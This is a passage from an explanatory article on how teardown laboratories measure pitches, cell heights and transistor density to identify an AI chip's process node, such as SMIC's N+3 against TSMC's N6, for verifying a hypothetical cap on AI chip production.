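# Establishing an AI chip's process node by teardown

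## What a process node is and why a chip cap would depend on it

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. The industry labels each generation with a length, such as "7nm" or "5nm", and a smaller number usually means a newer process that packs more transistors into the same area of silicon. Chipmakers do not always disclose which process they used, but specialist laboratories can often find out by teardown, which involves taking a finished product apart, opening its chips, photographing the structures inside with electron microscopes and measuring them. Chip designers, market analysts and strategists buy the results. Governments might also want them if they agreed to limit the production of AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. They would have to decide how much each chip counts towards the limit, and how much computing a piece of silicon can do depends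 heavily on its node.

### How a chip is built

A chip factory builds many copies of one circuit on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then saws the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The die of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor covers about 140 mm², according to *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a teardown by the research firm SemiAnalysis. AI chips are usually much larger, and a single package may hold several dies, side by side or stacked. Huawei designs its processors and has them made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the most advanced in mainland China is SMIC.

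Billions of transistors sit in the silicon at the bottom of the die. A transistor is an electrical switch. Current runs through a channel from one terminal (the source) to another (the drain), and a third terminal (the gate) turns the current on or off. In older transistors the channel lay flat in the surface of the silicon. In 2011, at its 22nm node, Intel switched to the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin of silicon and the gate wraps over its top and sides. The rest of the industry followed. Seen from above, the fins run in parallel lines and the gates cross them at right angles. A transistor normally has two or more fins under one gate, because each extra fin lets it carry more current.

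Metal wires connect the transistors, in layers that engineers number upward from M0. M0 lies right above the fins. It links terminals inside one small circuit and carries the power supply along that circuit's edges. M1 runs at right angles to M0. M2 is the first layer whose wires run from one small circuit to the next. Wires in higher layers are thicker and farther apart. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found a wire every 32.5 nm on M0 and one every 4,600 nm on M13, the top layer.

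Designers build logic from a library of standard cells instead of placing transistors one by one. These cells are small ready-made circuits that all have the same height, so they fit together in rows. A row contains transistors of two complementary types, one type along each side, and a gate that crosses the row controls one of each. Because this layout repeats, a laboratory can cut through almost any logic block and find the same few dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner cut through three different kinds of processor core in the Kirin 9030 and measured a cell height of 228 nm in each.

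### How node names lost their meaning

Process nodes were once named after a length measured on the chip. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), an industry forecast, traces the name to the half-pitch of the tightest wiring layer, which is half the distance from one wire to the next. Through the 1970s, the 1980s and most of the 1990s, the half-pitch was practically equal to the gate length, the distance the gate spans between source and drain, so one number indicated both how dense a chip was and how fast its transistors switched. Each generation cut both lengths to about 70% of their previous value, which roughly halved the area of a circuit (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

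In the 1990s chipmakers began to shrink the gate faster than the wires, because shorter gates made processors faster, which helped sell computers. Some companies then named their nodes after the average of half-pitch and gate length, which gave a more impressive number, and later some used the gate length alone. Eventually, by IEEE's account, each new node's name was simply 70% of the previous one's, whatever the chip's dimensions, which produced the sequence 14, 10, 7, 5. Gates could be smaller or larger than the node's name. Moore reported in *The Node Is Nonsense* that transistors of the 130nm node had 70 nm gates, while Intel's 22nm transistors of 2011 had 26 nm gates, a 40 nm half-pitch and fins 8 nm wide, none of which matches the name.

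The same holds for the nodes that matter to an AI chip cap. IEEE lists the "5nm" generation with gates 48 nm apart and the closest wires 36 nm apart, and notes that the original definition would make it the 18nm node. On SMIC's latest 7nm-class process, the gates are 57 nm apart. Some features are smaller than 7 nm. Ahmad and Wagner's figures for the rounding of the fin tops imply fins a little over 5 nm wide on that process and a little over 6 nm wide on TSMC's comparable one. But neither process is named after its fin width, and a chip can be correctly labelled "7nm" even if nothing on it measures 7 nm.

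A foundry can also rename a process without changing it. Intel renamed its 10nm Enhanced SuperFin process "Intel 7", as EEJournal's *Intel Welcomes You to the Angstrom Era* recounts. The new name had some justification, since Jones (2017), in *Intel Manufacturing Day*, had already judged Intel's 10nm to be at least as dense as the 7nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Samsung's 4LPX is harder to defend. It has the same dimensions as the company's 5LPE, and *Nanometer Nonsense*, an editorial from TechInsights, the best-known teardown laboratory, treats it as a false 4nm milestone. Process names are a fair guide to relative density within one foundry's catalogue but a poor one between foundries.

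A laboratory therefore works from what it can measure, mostly pitches. A pitch is the distance from one structure to the next of the same kind. Ahmad and Wagner measured the values below on SMIC's N+3 process.

| Measurement | What it governs | SMIC N+3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | How tightly a transistor's fins stand, and so how many fit into a cell | 30–32 nm |
| Gate pitch | The width of a standard cell | 57 nm |
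| M0 pitch | How many wires fit inside a cell | 32.5 nm |
| M2 pitch | How many wires can run along a row of cells to connect them | 40 nm |
| Cell height | The height of every row of logic | 228 nm |

Engineers often express cell height in tracks, the number of M2 wires that would fit into it. N+3's cell height of 228 nm and M2 pitch of 40 nm give it a 5.7-track cell. Cell height and width determine how much area a circuit occupies, so analysts use them to calculate transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre. No single pitch is enough to identify the node. When TechInsights examined SMIC's first process of this class in 2022, the gate pitch and M2 pitch matched those of TSMC's 10nm node, and the fin pitch was larger than TSMC's. Yet the cells were only 6 tracks high, against 8.25 at TSMC's 10nm, and other space-saving features helped bring the density to 89 million.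 *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (Jones, 2022) found this density very similar to that of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes. Jones called SMIC's a 7nm "class" process, which is about as precise as a node name can be.

### The processes of TSMC and SMIC

TSMC's N7 is the usual reference point for 7nm. By TSMC's own figures, it has three times the logic density of N16, the company's 16nm process. N6, in volume production since 2020, is a refinement of N7 with 18% more logic density, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. TSMC says N5, the next full generation, has 1.8 times the density of N7, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Talks 7nm, 5nm, Yield, And Next-Gen 5G And HPC Packaging*. These figures come from the company selling the processes, and real chips rarely gain as much because memory and other circuits shrink less than logic.

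SMIC's process names don't include a length. TechInsights found N+1 in a Bitcoin-mining chip in 2022. N+2 followed in late 2023 with Huawei's Kirin 9000s phone processor, and Huawei has also used it for its Ascend AI chips. N+3 appeared in the Kirin 9030 at the end of 2025. SMIC had published no roadmap showing where N+3 fit, and observers guessed that it was 5nm, 6nm or an improved N+2 until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it as a scaled-down 7nm-class process, well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner later put its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly above the 107.7 million they calculated for TSMC's N6.

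SMIC reached that density without the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses for N6. Foundries print a chip's patterns with light, and the wavelength limits how fine the patterns can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light, and even the best cannot print lines less than about 72 nm apart in one exposure. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and, according to IEEE, could print lines 36 nm apart in one exposure by 2020. The United States has kept EUV machines from reaching China, so SMIC has only DUV machines.

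Foundries get round this by multi-patterning. In its most common form, the foundry prints a coarse line, coats both its sides with a thin film and then removes the line. This leaves two thin walls and halves the pitch. A second round quarters it. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints a 128 nm pattern for the fins of N+3 and quarters it to 32 nm. For the wires, half of 72 nm is 36 nm, so M1 at 38 nm and M2 at 40 nm need one round, while M0 at 32.5 nm needs two. Each round adds process steps, cost and chances for one pattern to land slightly out of line with another. But TSMC's first N7 also used no EUV, and Jones thought even 5nm and 3nm theoretically possible without it, at great expense, so an agreement could not simply assume that a country without EUV machines stays at 7nm.

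### A cap that weights silicon by node

Suppose an agreement limits how much AI silicon a country may produce in a year. Limiting the number of chips would work poorly, because one package can contain a single small die or several very large ones. Limiting total die area would be better, and area is easy to measure, but a simple area cap treats dense and sparse processes alike. On TSMC's figures, a country that moved its whole allowance from N16 to N7 would get roughly three times as much logic from the same area while staying within the cap.

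A node-adjusted cap corrects for this by giving each process a weight. The quantity under the limit is the sum, over all dies, of each die's area times the weight of the node that made it:

W = A₁w₁ + A₂w₂ + … + Aₙwₙ

Here A is the area of a die in square millimetres, w is the weight of its node, and W must stay below the agreed ceiling. If the weights followed TSMC's density figures, with N7 set at 1, the weight would be about 0.33 for N16, 1.18 for N6 and 1.8 for N5. A 600 mm² die would count for 200 units towards the ceiling on N16, 600 on N7 and 1,080 on N5.

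Density is an imperfect proxy for computing power. SMIC's N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's N6, yet Ahmad and Wagner rate it behind N6 in process maturity and cost, and weights based on density alone would still count N+3 silicon slightly more heavily. Negotiators might prefer another basis for the weights, but the formula would still require the node of every die.

The node has to be established for every die, not just every package, because a package can now contain dies made on different processes. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) describes photographs showing that Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in autumn 2026, stacks two dies of about 120.65 mm² each, one for logic and one for memory. One commentator judges from photographs that the logic die is N+3 and the memory die N+2. This is no substitute for measuring pitches, but if it is right, the two dies would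 carry different weights under the cap. An inspector who measured the chip from above would also miss half of its silicon. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei claims a 55% gain in transistor density at an unchanged node. As Ahmad and Wagner point out, Huawei counts density per unit of package footprint, so a second layer of transistors raises the figure even if neither die is any denser than before.

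The weights give a party a reason to declare an older node than the one it used. With the weights above, a party that declared its N5 dies as N7 could make 80% more of them than the agreement allows. Declaring N7 dies as N16 would triple its allowance, while declaring N6 dies as N7 would add only 18%, so the incentive is greatest where the physical difference between the nodes is also largest. Foundries have the opposite incentive commercially, and like their processes to sound newer than they are.

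A declaration can be false without being a clear lie, because sources label the same node differently. Design & Reuse's *Chinese SMIC Achieves 5 nm Production on N+3 Node Without EUV Tools* (2025) cites the TechInsights analysis of the Kirin 9030 but describes N+3 as "5 nm-class", where TechInsights wrote "7nm-class". If a cap based its weights on those two labels, the choice between them would change how much every N+3 die counts toward the cap by a factor of 1.8. It would be better to base the weights on measured dimensions and use the names as shorthand.

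Checking a declaration by teardown then means answering three questions: which node the measured dimensions correspond to, which foundry made the chip, and which factory it came from. Answering one does not settle the others. The foundry matters because a limit on a country's production requires counting each die against the right country. The designer's name does not identify the foundry, since TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9000 on N5 but SMIC made its successor, the Kirin 9000s, on N+2. Recognising the process does not always identify the factory either. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

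The tested chip may not represent the others. A teardown destroys its sample and examines only a few spots on it, and Ahmad and Wagner warn that their own fin measurements come from a handful of cuts. A cap would cover a whole year's production, but a laboratory may correctly identify one chip's node and foundry without knowing whether the next chip with the same markings came off the same production line.

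## Obtaining a chip, opening it and imaging its layers

A teardown begins with a chip that the laboratory is able to destroy, preferably in several copies. The steps after that follow a fairly standard order. For *HiSilicon Kirin 9000 SoC*, a commercial report on Huawei's last flagship phone processor from TSMC, Yole SystemPlus took apart the phone, X-rayed the package, cut through it, stripped the processor die, and finally took electron-microscope images along and across a fin. Several of these steps destroy what the earlier ones examined, so a laboratory can't easily go back to an earlier step.

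### Getting hold of a sample

Phone processors are easy to get. A laboratory can buy the phone in a shop without saying why, and can buy another if the first chip breaks. Taking the chip apart is also legal in the main markets. Torrance and James point out in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering* that US law expressly allows reverse-engineering a chip for teaching, analysis or evaluation, and that Japan and the European Union have similar laws.

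AI accelerators are much harder to get. Huawei sells its Ascend processors mostly inside servers and larger systems, to companies and public bodies that run data centres. There are few buyers, each unit is expensive, and the seller usually knows where it went. A customer who gives one up for destruction loses the hardware and may also lose the supplier. Some samples still reach laboratories. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened multiple samples of the Ascend 910C. But a laboratory that depends on whatever units leave the data centres cannot choose what it examines. An agreement limiting AI chips would therefore have to give inspectors a right to samples.

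Before opening anything, the laboratory records where the chip came from. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC 7nm N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Series Floorplan* (2026), for example, gives the phone model, the marking on the package and the name of the die inside. Each unit needs its own record, because two products with the same name can contain different chips. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from Samsung in some of their Mate 80 Pro Max phones and memory from CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer, in others. The CXMT package had a date code for week 45 of 2025. An inspector would also want to document who had held the chip since it left the factory, because otherwise the party under inspection could say that somebody had swapped it.

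### China's listing of TechInsights

TechInsights' findings on the Ascend 910C became public on 3 October 2025. Six days later, China's commerce ministry put the company on its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign organisations it accuses of harming China's security or companies. Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025) reports that the listing bars TechInsights from China-related imports and exports and from new investments in China. The listing also bars organisations and individuals in China from doing business or cooperating with TechInsights, and in particular from sending it data or sensitive information.

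The last of these prohibitions, the ban on data, seems to have been new. CISTEC's *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025), an analysis by a Japanese export-control body, notes that earlier listings mainly restricted trade and investment, and suggests that the ministry added the ban with TechInsights in mind. The announcement names ten TechInsights companies, including those in Japan, South Korea and the United States, so the firm cannot simply buy through a subsidiary. China's rules also let the ministry fine the firm or refuse entry to its staff, but the announcement imposed neither penalty.

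In its published remarks, the ministry (MOFCOM) accused the listed organisations of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements" about China and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies, but it did not mention any particular teardown. Most of the other organisations on the list are defence contractors, and Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* attributes TechInsights' inclusion mainly to its investigations of Huawei. Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) also links the listing to that work.

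TechInsights still obtained phones after the listing. It published its first analysis of the Kirin 9030 on 11 December 2025, two months after the listing, and a fuller one in March 2026. This is weak evidence that it can still obtain accelerators, because for those it would more often need a willing seller inside China. Such a seller would now be breaking Chinese law, as would a Chinese laboratory that sent TechInsights its own images of a chip. China relaxed some listings in November 2025, but according to Xinhua's *China adjusts unreliable entity list measures for some US firms* (2025), the relief covered measures against US companies from March and April of that year. Global Trade Alert's *China* entry for the October measure gives no revocation date.

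SemiAnalysis is not among the 14 names. Ahmad and Wagner say that its Oregon laboratory took about a year and a half to build, and that TechInsights had faced almost no credible competition for decades. They have an interest in making the second claim, since SemiAnalysis now competes with TechInsights. Still, if only a few firms can do this work, a government can obstruct much of it by blacklisting one of them. Inspectors under an agreement would need their own laboratory or guaranteed access to several.

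### From the package to the bare die

Torrance and James wrote their overview in 2009, when they worked at Chipworks, a Canadian teardown laboratory. The most advanced chips they handled at the time were 45nm, but the early steps they describe have changed little since.

The laboratory X-rays the package first, because this leaves it intact. A computed tomography (CT) scanner combines X-ray images taken from many angles into a three-dimensional view, which shows how many dies the package holds, how large they are and how they are stacked. When Chipworks examined an Apple iPod nano, X-ray and optical images showed that each 64-gigabit memory component was really two packages, one on top of the other, with four 8-gigabit dies in each. Ahmad and Wagner used CT to estimate the size of the CXMT memory dies and found it consistent with the known density of that company's process. CT cannot establish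 the node of a logic chip, because transistors are far too small for the scanner to resolve, but it does show an inspector which dies need identifying.

The laboratory next removes the package, usually with an acid bath if it is plastic. The acid dissolves the packaging material and leaves the die intact. Asadi (2021), in *IC Reverse Engineering*, lists sulfuric acid, nitric acid and mixtures of the two, and stresses temperature control. Ceramic packages instead need heat or mechanical force to lift off a lid or polish the ceramic away. In the Kirin 9030, a separate memory package sits on top of the processor, held by solder bumps with a filler between them, and the laboratory must remove it to reach the processor. Removing packages destroys their markings and the evidence of how the manufacturer assembled them, so the laboratory photographs and, if necessary, cross-sections them beforehand.

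The laboratory photographs the whole bare die under an optical microscope. The photograph gives the die's area, which is one of the two quantities that a node-adjusted cap needs, and often shows a marking. This marking may differ from the one on the package. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9020 (Huawei Mate 70 Series, N+2) Floorplan Analysis* lists the package as Hi36C0-GFCV110 and the die as WH231203. A die marking helps a laboratory recognise the same design in another product, but it proves nothing about the process because it is only a pattern that the designer chose to include.

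Once the laboratory has removed enough of the wiring, a die photograph also shows the large blocks (processor cores, graphics and memory). The laboratory uses the photograph to find the regions of ordinary logic and memory that it will later slice. The photograph gives only indirect evidence of the node. Torrance and James put the limit of optical imaging at the 250nm generation, and from 180nm onward the smallest features need an electron microscope. An analyst can still compare the area of the same kind of block on two chips. Between the Kirin 9020 and the Kirin 9030, a memory array of unchanged capacity shrank by 18%, which suggests a denser process. But designers can also shrink a block by rearranging its layout, and Ahmad and Wagner think layout accounts for part of the reduction in the processor cores' area.

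### Removing layers

To see the wiring from above, the laboratory strips the die one layer at a time with plasma, liquid chemicals and polishing. Keeping the surface flat is difficult, and if one corner of the die wears down faster than another, a single photograph will show two layers. Torrance and James describe a 65 nm phone chip whose metal layers ranged from 0.15 to 1.4 micrometres in thickness, with some of the insulating layers between them as thin as 47 nm. Each material responds differently to each chemical, and a modern laboratory at the time kept more than a hundred recipes. Torrance and James advise cutting a cross-section of an unfamiliar chip to learn the thickness and composition of every layer before choosing a recipe.

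A scanning electron microscope (SEM) then images each exposed layer by sweeping a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and detecting the electrons that come back. Chipworks' microscopes moved the sample automatically overnight, and software joined the thousands of images of each layer. Exposing the next layer destroys the current one, so a mistake means starting again with another chip.

Copying out a chip's circuit diagram requires complete delayering, because every wire and transistor has to be traced, but identifying the process requires much less. A view from above can show how gates and cells repeat, but it shows little about a fin's shape or a wire's materials. Torrance and James therefore treat cross-sections as the main source of data on a process, and the published measurements of SMIC's N+3 also come largely from them.

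### Cutting across the fins and across the gates

The most detailed images come from a transmission electron microscope (TEM), which sends electrons through the sample instead of bouncing them off it. The sample usually has to be less than 100 nm thick. An operator makes one with a focused ion beam, a stream of heavy charged atoms that can erode material at a chosen spot. The beam digs a trench on either side of the spot, leaving a thin wall between them. The operator cuts the wall free, lifts it out with a fine needle and thins it further. Instruments that combine the ion beam with an SEM let the operator watch the cut, and the equipment maker Thermo Fisher sells one that prepares TEM slices automatically. Some university and commercial laboratories rent out ion beams and SEMs for a few hundred dollars an hour.

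Thickness matters because a TEM image flattens the whole slice into two dimensions. With gates 57 nm apart, a 100 nm slice cut parallel to them would always include at least one gate and the space beside it, and the image would overlay the two. Cutting destroys only a tiny part of the die, so a laboratory can take many slices from one chip, provided it has not already stripped the layers it wants to see.

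The direction of the cut determines which pitches are visible. M0 and M2 wires run parallel to the fins, while M1 and M3 wires run parallel to the gates. A slice shows the spacing of lines that cross it at right angles, because they appear end-on as a row of separate shapes. A line parallel to the slice appears as one long bar or not at all, so its pitch cannot be measured there.

| Cut | Direction of the slice | Lines that appear end-on | What the laboratory can measure |
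|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-cut | Across the fins, parallel to the gates | Fins, M0, M2 | Fin pitch, cell height, M0 and M2 pitch |
| Gate-cut | Across the gates, parallel to the fins | Gates, M1, M3 | Gate pitch, M1 and M3 pitch |

Calculating transistor density requires the cell height from a fin-cut and the gate pitch from a gate-cut, so an inspector needs at least two slices from every die. The slices also have to be well aligned, because a cut that crosses the fins at an angle makes them look farther apart than they are.

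The area examined is very small. Ahmad and Wagner's images of standard cells are 562.5 nm wide, enough to show a little over two rows of N+3 logic. A square 600 mm² die would be more than 40,000 times as wide. To show the full stack of wiring, they used a wider view of 4.59 micrometres, which shows the lowest layers in less detail.

The target is so small that a cut can easily miss it. While looking for a second type of logic cell in the Kirin 9030's graphics processor, SemiAnalysis's engineers cut into a block of memory next to the logic instead. Its rows had three fins on one side and five on the other, which looked like an unusual logic design. If the engineers had taken it for logic, they would have reported a cell height of 406 nm for a process whose logic cells are 228 nm high.

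They discovered the error with energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy (EDS). When the electron beam hits an atom, the atom can give off an X-ray whose energy depends on the element. A detector on the microscope sorts these X-rays by energy to map the elements in the slice. EDS needs no further cutting and shows, for instance, which metal fills a wire and which materials surround a gate. These materials are part of the foundry's process, so they can help distinguish two processes with similar pitches. Chemical analysis becomes harder as structures shrink, and for the thinnest layers Torrance and James compare it to counting atoms. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) combines SEM, TEM and materials analysis for the transistors and the wiring above them.

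### A chip with two stacked dies

Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two dies of the same size, needs more cuts. The video channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes two dies joined copper to copper, so their wiring connects directly. About 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die bring power and signals from the package. Most of the large blocks are split between the two dies. In the fastest processor core, for example, most of the circuits that do calculations are in the upper die and the nearest memory is below them.

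Ahmad and Wagner explain that this kind of stacking bonds the dies face to face. Their wiring meets in the middle and their transistors lie on the outer sides, micrometres apart. An image that shows fins clearly is less than one micrometre wide, so it cannot show the transistors of both dies. Each die needs its own fin-cut and gate-cut, four slices in all, because the two may come from different processes. Stripping the chip from above is also more awkward, because the laboratory has to destroy the whole upper die to reach the lower one and may need a second chip.

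As of early December 2026, neither TechInsights nor SemiAnalysis appears to have published a detailed measurement of the Kirin 9050 Pro's process. Bùi says the computing die is made on N+3 and the other die on N+2, but notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. The claim matches the reading of the die photographs that IT之家 reported, but nobody else can check it without published pitches. Bùi also equates N+2 with TSMC's N6, which is generous, since Ahmad and Wagner's measurements put the newer N+3 at about the level of N6.

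Huawei's figures offer a rough check. IT之家 reports that the company puts the chip's equivalent density at about 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro. The new figure counts both layers over one footprint, so each square millimetre of silicon holds about 119 million, 23% less than in the older chip. An older process in one of the dies would help explain the drop. The calculation cannot replace four slices, though, because the drop could also come from a different mix of circuits or from the vertical connections, which Geekerwan estimates take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area.

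### Imaging without cutting

Inspections would be easier if a chip could be identified without destroying it. The owner of an expensive accelerator might agree more readily to a test, and a second laboratory could still examine the chip if the result were disputed. The most promising technique is X-ray ptychography. X-rays penetrate much deeper into a chip than electrons do, but no existing lens can focus them finely enough to show a modern transistor. Ptychography instead uses a computer to reconstruct the image from scattered X-rays. The beam illuminates a small spot on the sample, and a detector behind the sample records the scattering pattern. The sample then moves by less than the width of the beam, so that the next spot overlaps the last. Because each part of the sample contributes to several patterns, an algorithm can work out the one structure that would produce them all. Repeating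 the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland has led this work at its synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that produces intense X-rays. In 2017 its researchers imaged a computer chip at a resolution of 15 nm. They could not improve on this until they found that the beam was wobbling slightly during each exposure and blurring the pattern. As the institute's *New X-ray world record* explains, they replaced each long exposure with many short ones, grouped those in which the beam was in the same position, and added up each group. This brought the resolution to 4 nm in 2024, on a commercial chip of the 7nm generation. *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024) reports detail down to individual transistors.

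A resolution of 4 nm is enough for the pitches of a 7nm-class process. Fins 32 nm apart have to be distinguished from gaps a few tens of nanometres wide, and the closest wires on N+3 have a pitch of 32.5 nm, so wire and gap are each about 16 nm wide if they are equal. But the researchers scanned only a piece less than 5 micrometres across, which they cut out with a focused ion beam and mounted on a pin. This destroyed the chip much as preparing a TEM sample would.

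The institute has also developed a version called laminography, which images flat samples without needing an isolated piece. It imaged a 16nm FinFET chip at a resolution of 18.9 nm. That might be enough to separate gates 57 nm apart, but it is too coarse for N+3's fins or closest wires. No published scan has yet reached the 4 nm resolution on an uncut die.

Time is the other obstacle. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that the 4 nm image took 40 hours of data collection, which brighter X-ray sources could in theory reduce to one hour. A die of 600 mm² has room for about 30 million areas the size of that sample. Scanning them all would take roughly 140,000 years at 40 hours each, or about 3,500 years at one hour each. *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges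 that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. It proposes using the fact that chips consist mostly of flat layers and straight lines to speed up the scans, which would also reduce the radiation damage to the sample.

A few well-chosen spots on the die would be enough to identify a node, as they are with TEM slices, and at one hour per spot the scan would be quick enough. Getting a sharp image from a small region of a large die is harder. The depth over which the image stays sharp shrinks with the square of the resolution, so going from 16 nm to 4 nm reduces it by a factor of 16. Aidukas and colleagues have extended that depth at least tenfold with a new reconstruction method. Until somebody demonstrates 4 nm resolution on an uncut die, an inspector will have to destroy a 7nm-class chip to measure its fin pitch.

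## Measuring pitches and cell height and calculating transistor density

A laboratory can measure the pitches and cell height from images of a fin-cut and a gate-cut, then use them to calculate the transistor density. The calculation is simple, but it is harder to judge how accurate each measurement is. A 5% difference in one length can account for the whole difference in density between two processes.

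### Reading a pitch from an image

In a gate-cut through ordinary logic, the gates appear as a row of nearly identical shapes. The analyst measures from one edge of a gate to the same edge of another gate several places along, then divides the distance by the number of pitches it spans. Some of SemiAnalysis's gate-cut images are 562.5 nm wide, enough for nine gate pitches of 57 nm. Over nine pitches, misplacing the edge by 1 nm at each end changes the calculated pitch by at most about 0.2 nm, compared with up to 2 nm over a single pitch.

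The width of a line is harder to measure than the pitch, which is the distance from one line's left edge to the next line's left edge. An electron microscope shows an edge as a narrow band of changing brightness, and the analyst has to decide where in that band the edge lies. If every edge is placed 1 nm too far out, every line looks 2 nm too wide, but the pitch stays the same. Postek, Vladar and colleagues (1993), in *Interlaboratory Study on the Lithographically Produced Scanning Electron Microscope Magnification Standard Prototype*, therefore call pitch measurement self-compensating. They worked at NIST, the US national measurement institute, and asked outside laboratories to measure sample patterns. In one case, changing the energy of the electron beam changed the measured width of the same lines from 315 nm to 284 nm.

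Modern instruments are much more accurate, but widths are still hard to measure precisely at the scale of current chips. *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a comparison in which TEM, SEM and X-ray scattering measured lines about 13 nm wide. The three methods disagreed by somewhat more than their stated errors could easily explain, and the total uncertainty was ±0.8 nm, or about 6%. On a fin a little over 5 nm wide, the same error would be about 15%. Ahmad and Wagner report that fins on SMIC's N+3 are 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, against 7.8 times on TSMC's N6. That comparison depends on fin widths, so it is less reliable than any of their pitch measurements.

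Errors cancel in a pitch measurement only if the two edges are alike, and multi-patterning can make neighbouring lines slightly different. The thin M0 wires on N+3 alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width. If their centres are evenly spaced at 32.5 nm, the distance from one left edge to the next alternates between 31.25 and 33.75 nm, so a single interval would be more than 1 nm too short or too long. Averaging over two intervals, or four where the foundry used quadruple patterning, avoids this error.

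Averaging doesn't help if the image's scale is wrong, because every distance is then wrong by the same percentage. When Postek and colleagues checked 49 microscopes, the magnification errors had a standard deviation of 12%, and two instruments in the same laboratory differed by nearly 10%. A properly calibrated microscope stayed within about 1%. Those microscopes were in use in the early 1990s, and some were 15 years old, but calibration is still the largest source of error in the NIST procedure described in *Dimensional measurement of nanostructures with scanning electron microscopy* (Bertness, 2017). The operator first images a reference pattern of known pitch, calculates a correction factor, and then measures the unknown sample ten times under identical conditions. In a worked example, counting pixels contributes an error of 0.17% and the correction factor contributes 2.5%, mainly because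 the reference pattern's pitch is uncertain. An error of 2.5% in a gate pitch of 57 nm is 1.4 nm.

A TEM can use a better ruler, the spacing between planes of atoms in a silicon crystal, which physicists know very precisely. A sharp enough TEM image shows these planes as fine stripes. In *RM 8111*, Cresswell, Guthrie and colleagues (2006) counted the planes to calibrate the widths of a set of reference lines, with uncertainties as low as ±1.24 nm. Most of the silicon fins in a finished chip are crystals of the same kind, so if the planes are visible in a fin-cut, the laboratory can check the image's scale against the sample itself.

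### The measurements of N+3 and N6

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with MediaTek's Helio G99, a processor for cheap phones that TSMC makes on N6. The G99's die is only about 29 mm², but die size doesn't affect the pitches of a process. Ahmad and Wagner also describe how several dimensions changed from SMIC's N+2 to N+3, mostly as percentages, which the table converts back into lengths.

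| Dimension | SMIC N+2, mostly from percentage changes | SMIC N+3, Kirin 9030 | TSMC N6, Helio G99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | not given | 30–32 nm | 34 nm |
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm (measured as 43 nm) |
| M3 pitch | 44 nm | 44 nm | about 40 nm |
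| Memory cell | not given | 0.0463 µm² (eight transistors) | not given |

Some of these measurements can be checked against each other. N+3 has three M1 wires for every two gates, so its M1 pitch should be two-thirds of the 57 nm gate pitch, or 38 nm. N6 has one M1 wire per gate, so its gate and M1 pitches should be equal, and they are. Fin spacing provides a check on cell height. Each N+3 cell has two pairs of fins, and the fins in each pair are about 32 nm apart. The distances between neighbouring pairs alternate between 78 and 88 nm. The pattern therefore repeats every 32 + 78 + 32 + 88 = 230 nm, which is within 1% of the 228 nm cell height.

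The memory figures are less useful for comparing the two processes. SemiAnalysis cut through a cell of SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches, but that cell has eight transistors instead of the usual six. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that N+3's densest six-transistor cell would cover 0.0260 µm², close to the equivalent on Samsung's 7nm process. Nobody measured N+3's six-transistor cell, though, and without an SRAM measurement from the G99 there is no direct comparison with N6.

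### Calculating transistor density

The usual density formula comes from Mark Bohr, an Intel engineer who wanted foundries to publish a comparable number instead of relying on node names. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, Bohr argues that dividing a whole chip's transistor count by its area is unsuitable because the result depends heavily on design choices such as cache size. Multiplying the gate pitch by the closest metal pitch leaves out the layout of the standard cells. On that measure, N+3 would look 23% denser than N6 because its M0 wires are so close together, although its cells are only 5% smaller.

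Bohr's formula uses two common standard cells. One is a NAND gate with two inputs, among the simplest logic circuits, which has four transistors. The other is a scan flip-flop, which stores one bit and includes extra circuitry for testing the chip. The formula gives the small cell a weight of 60% and the large one 40%, to reflect a typical design:

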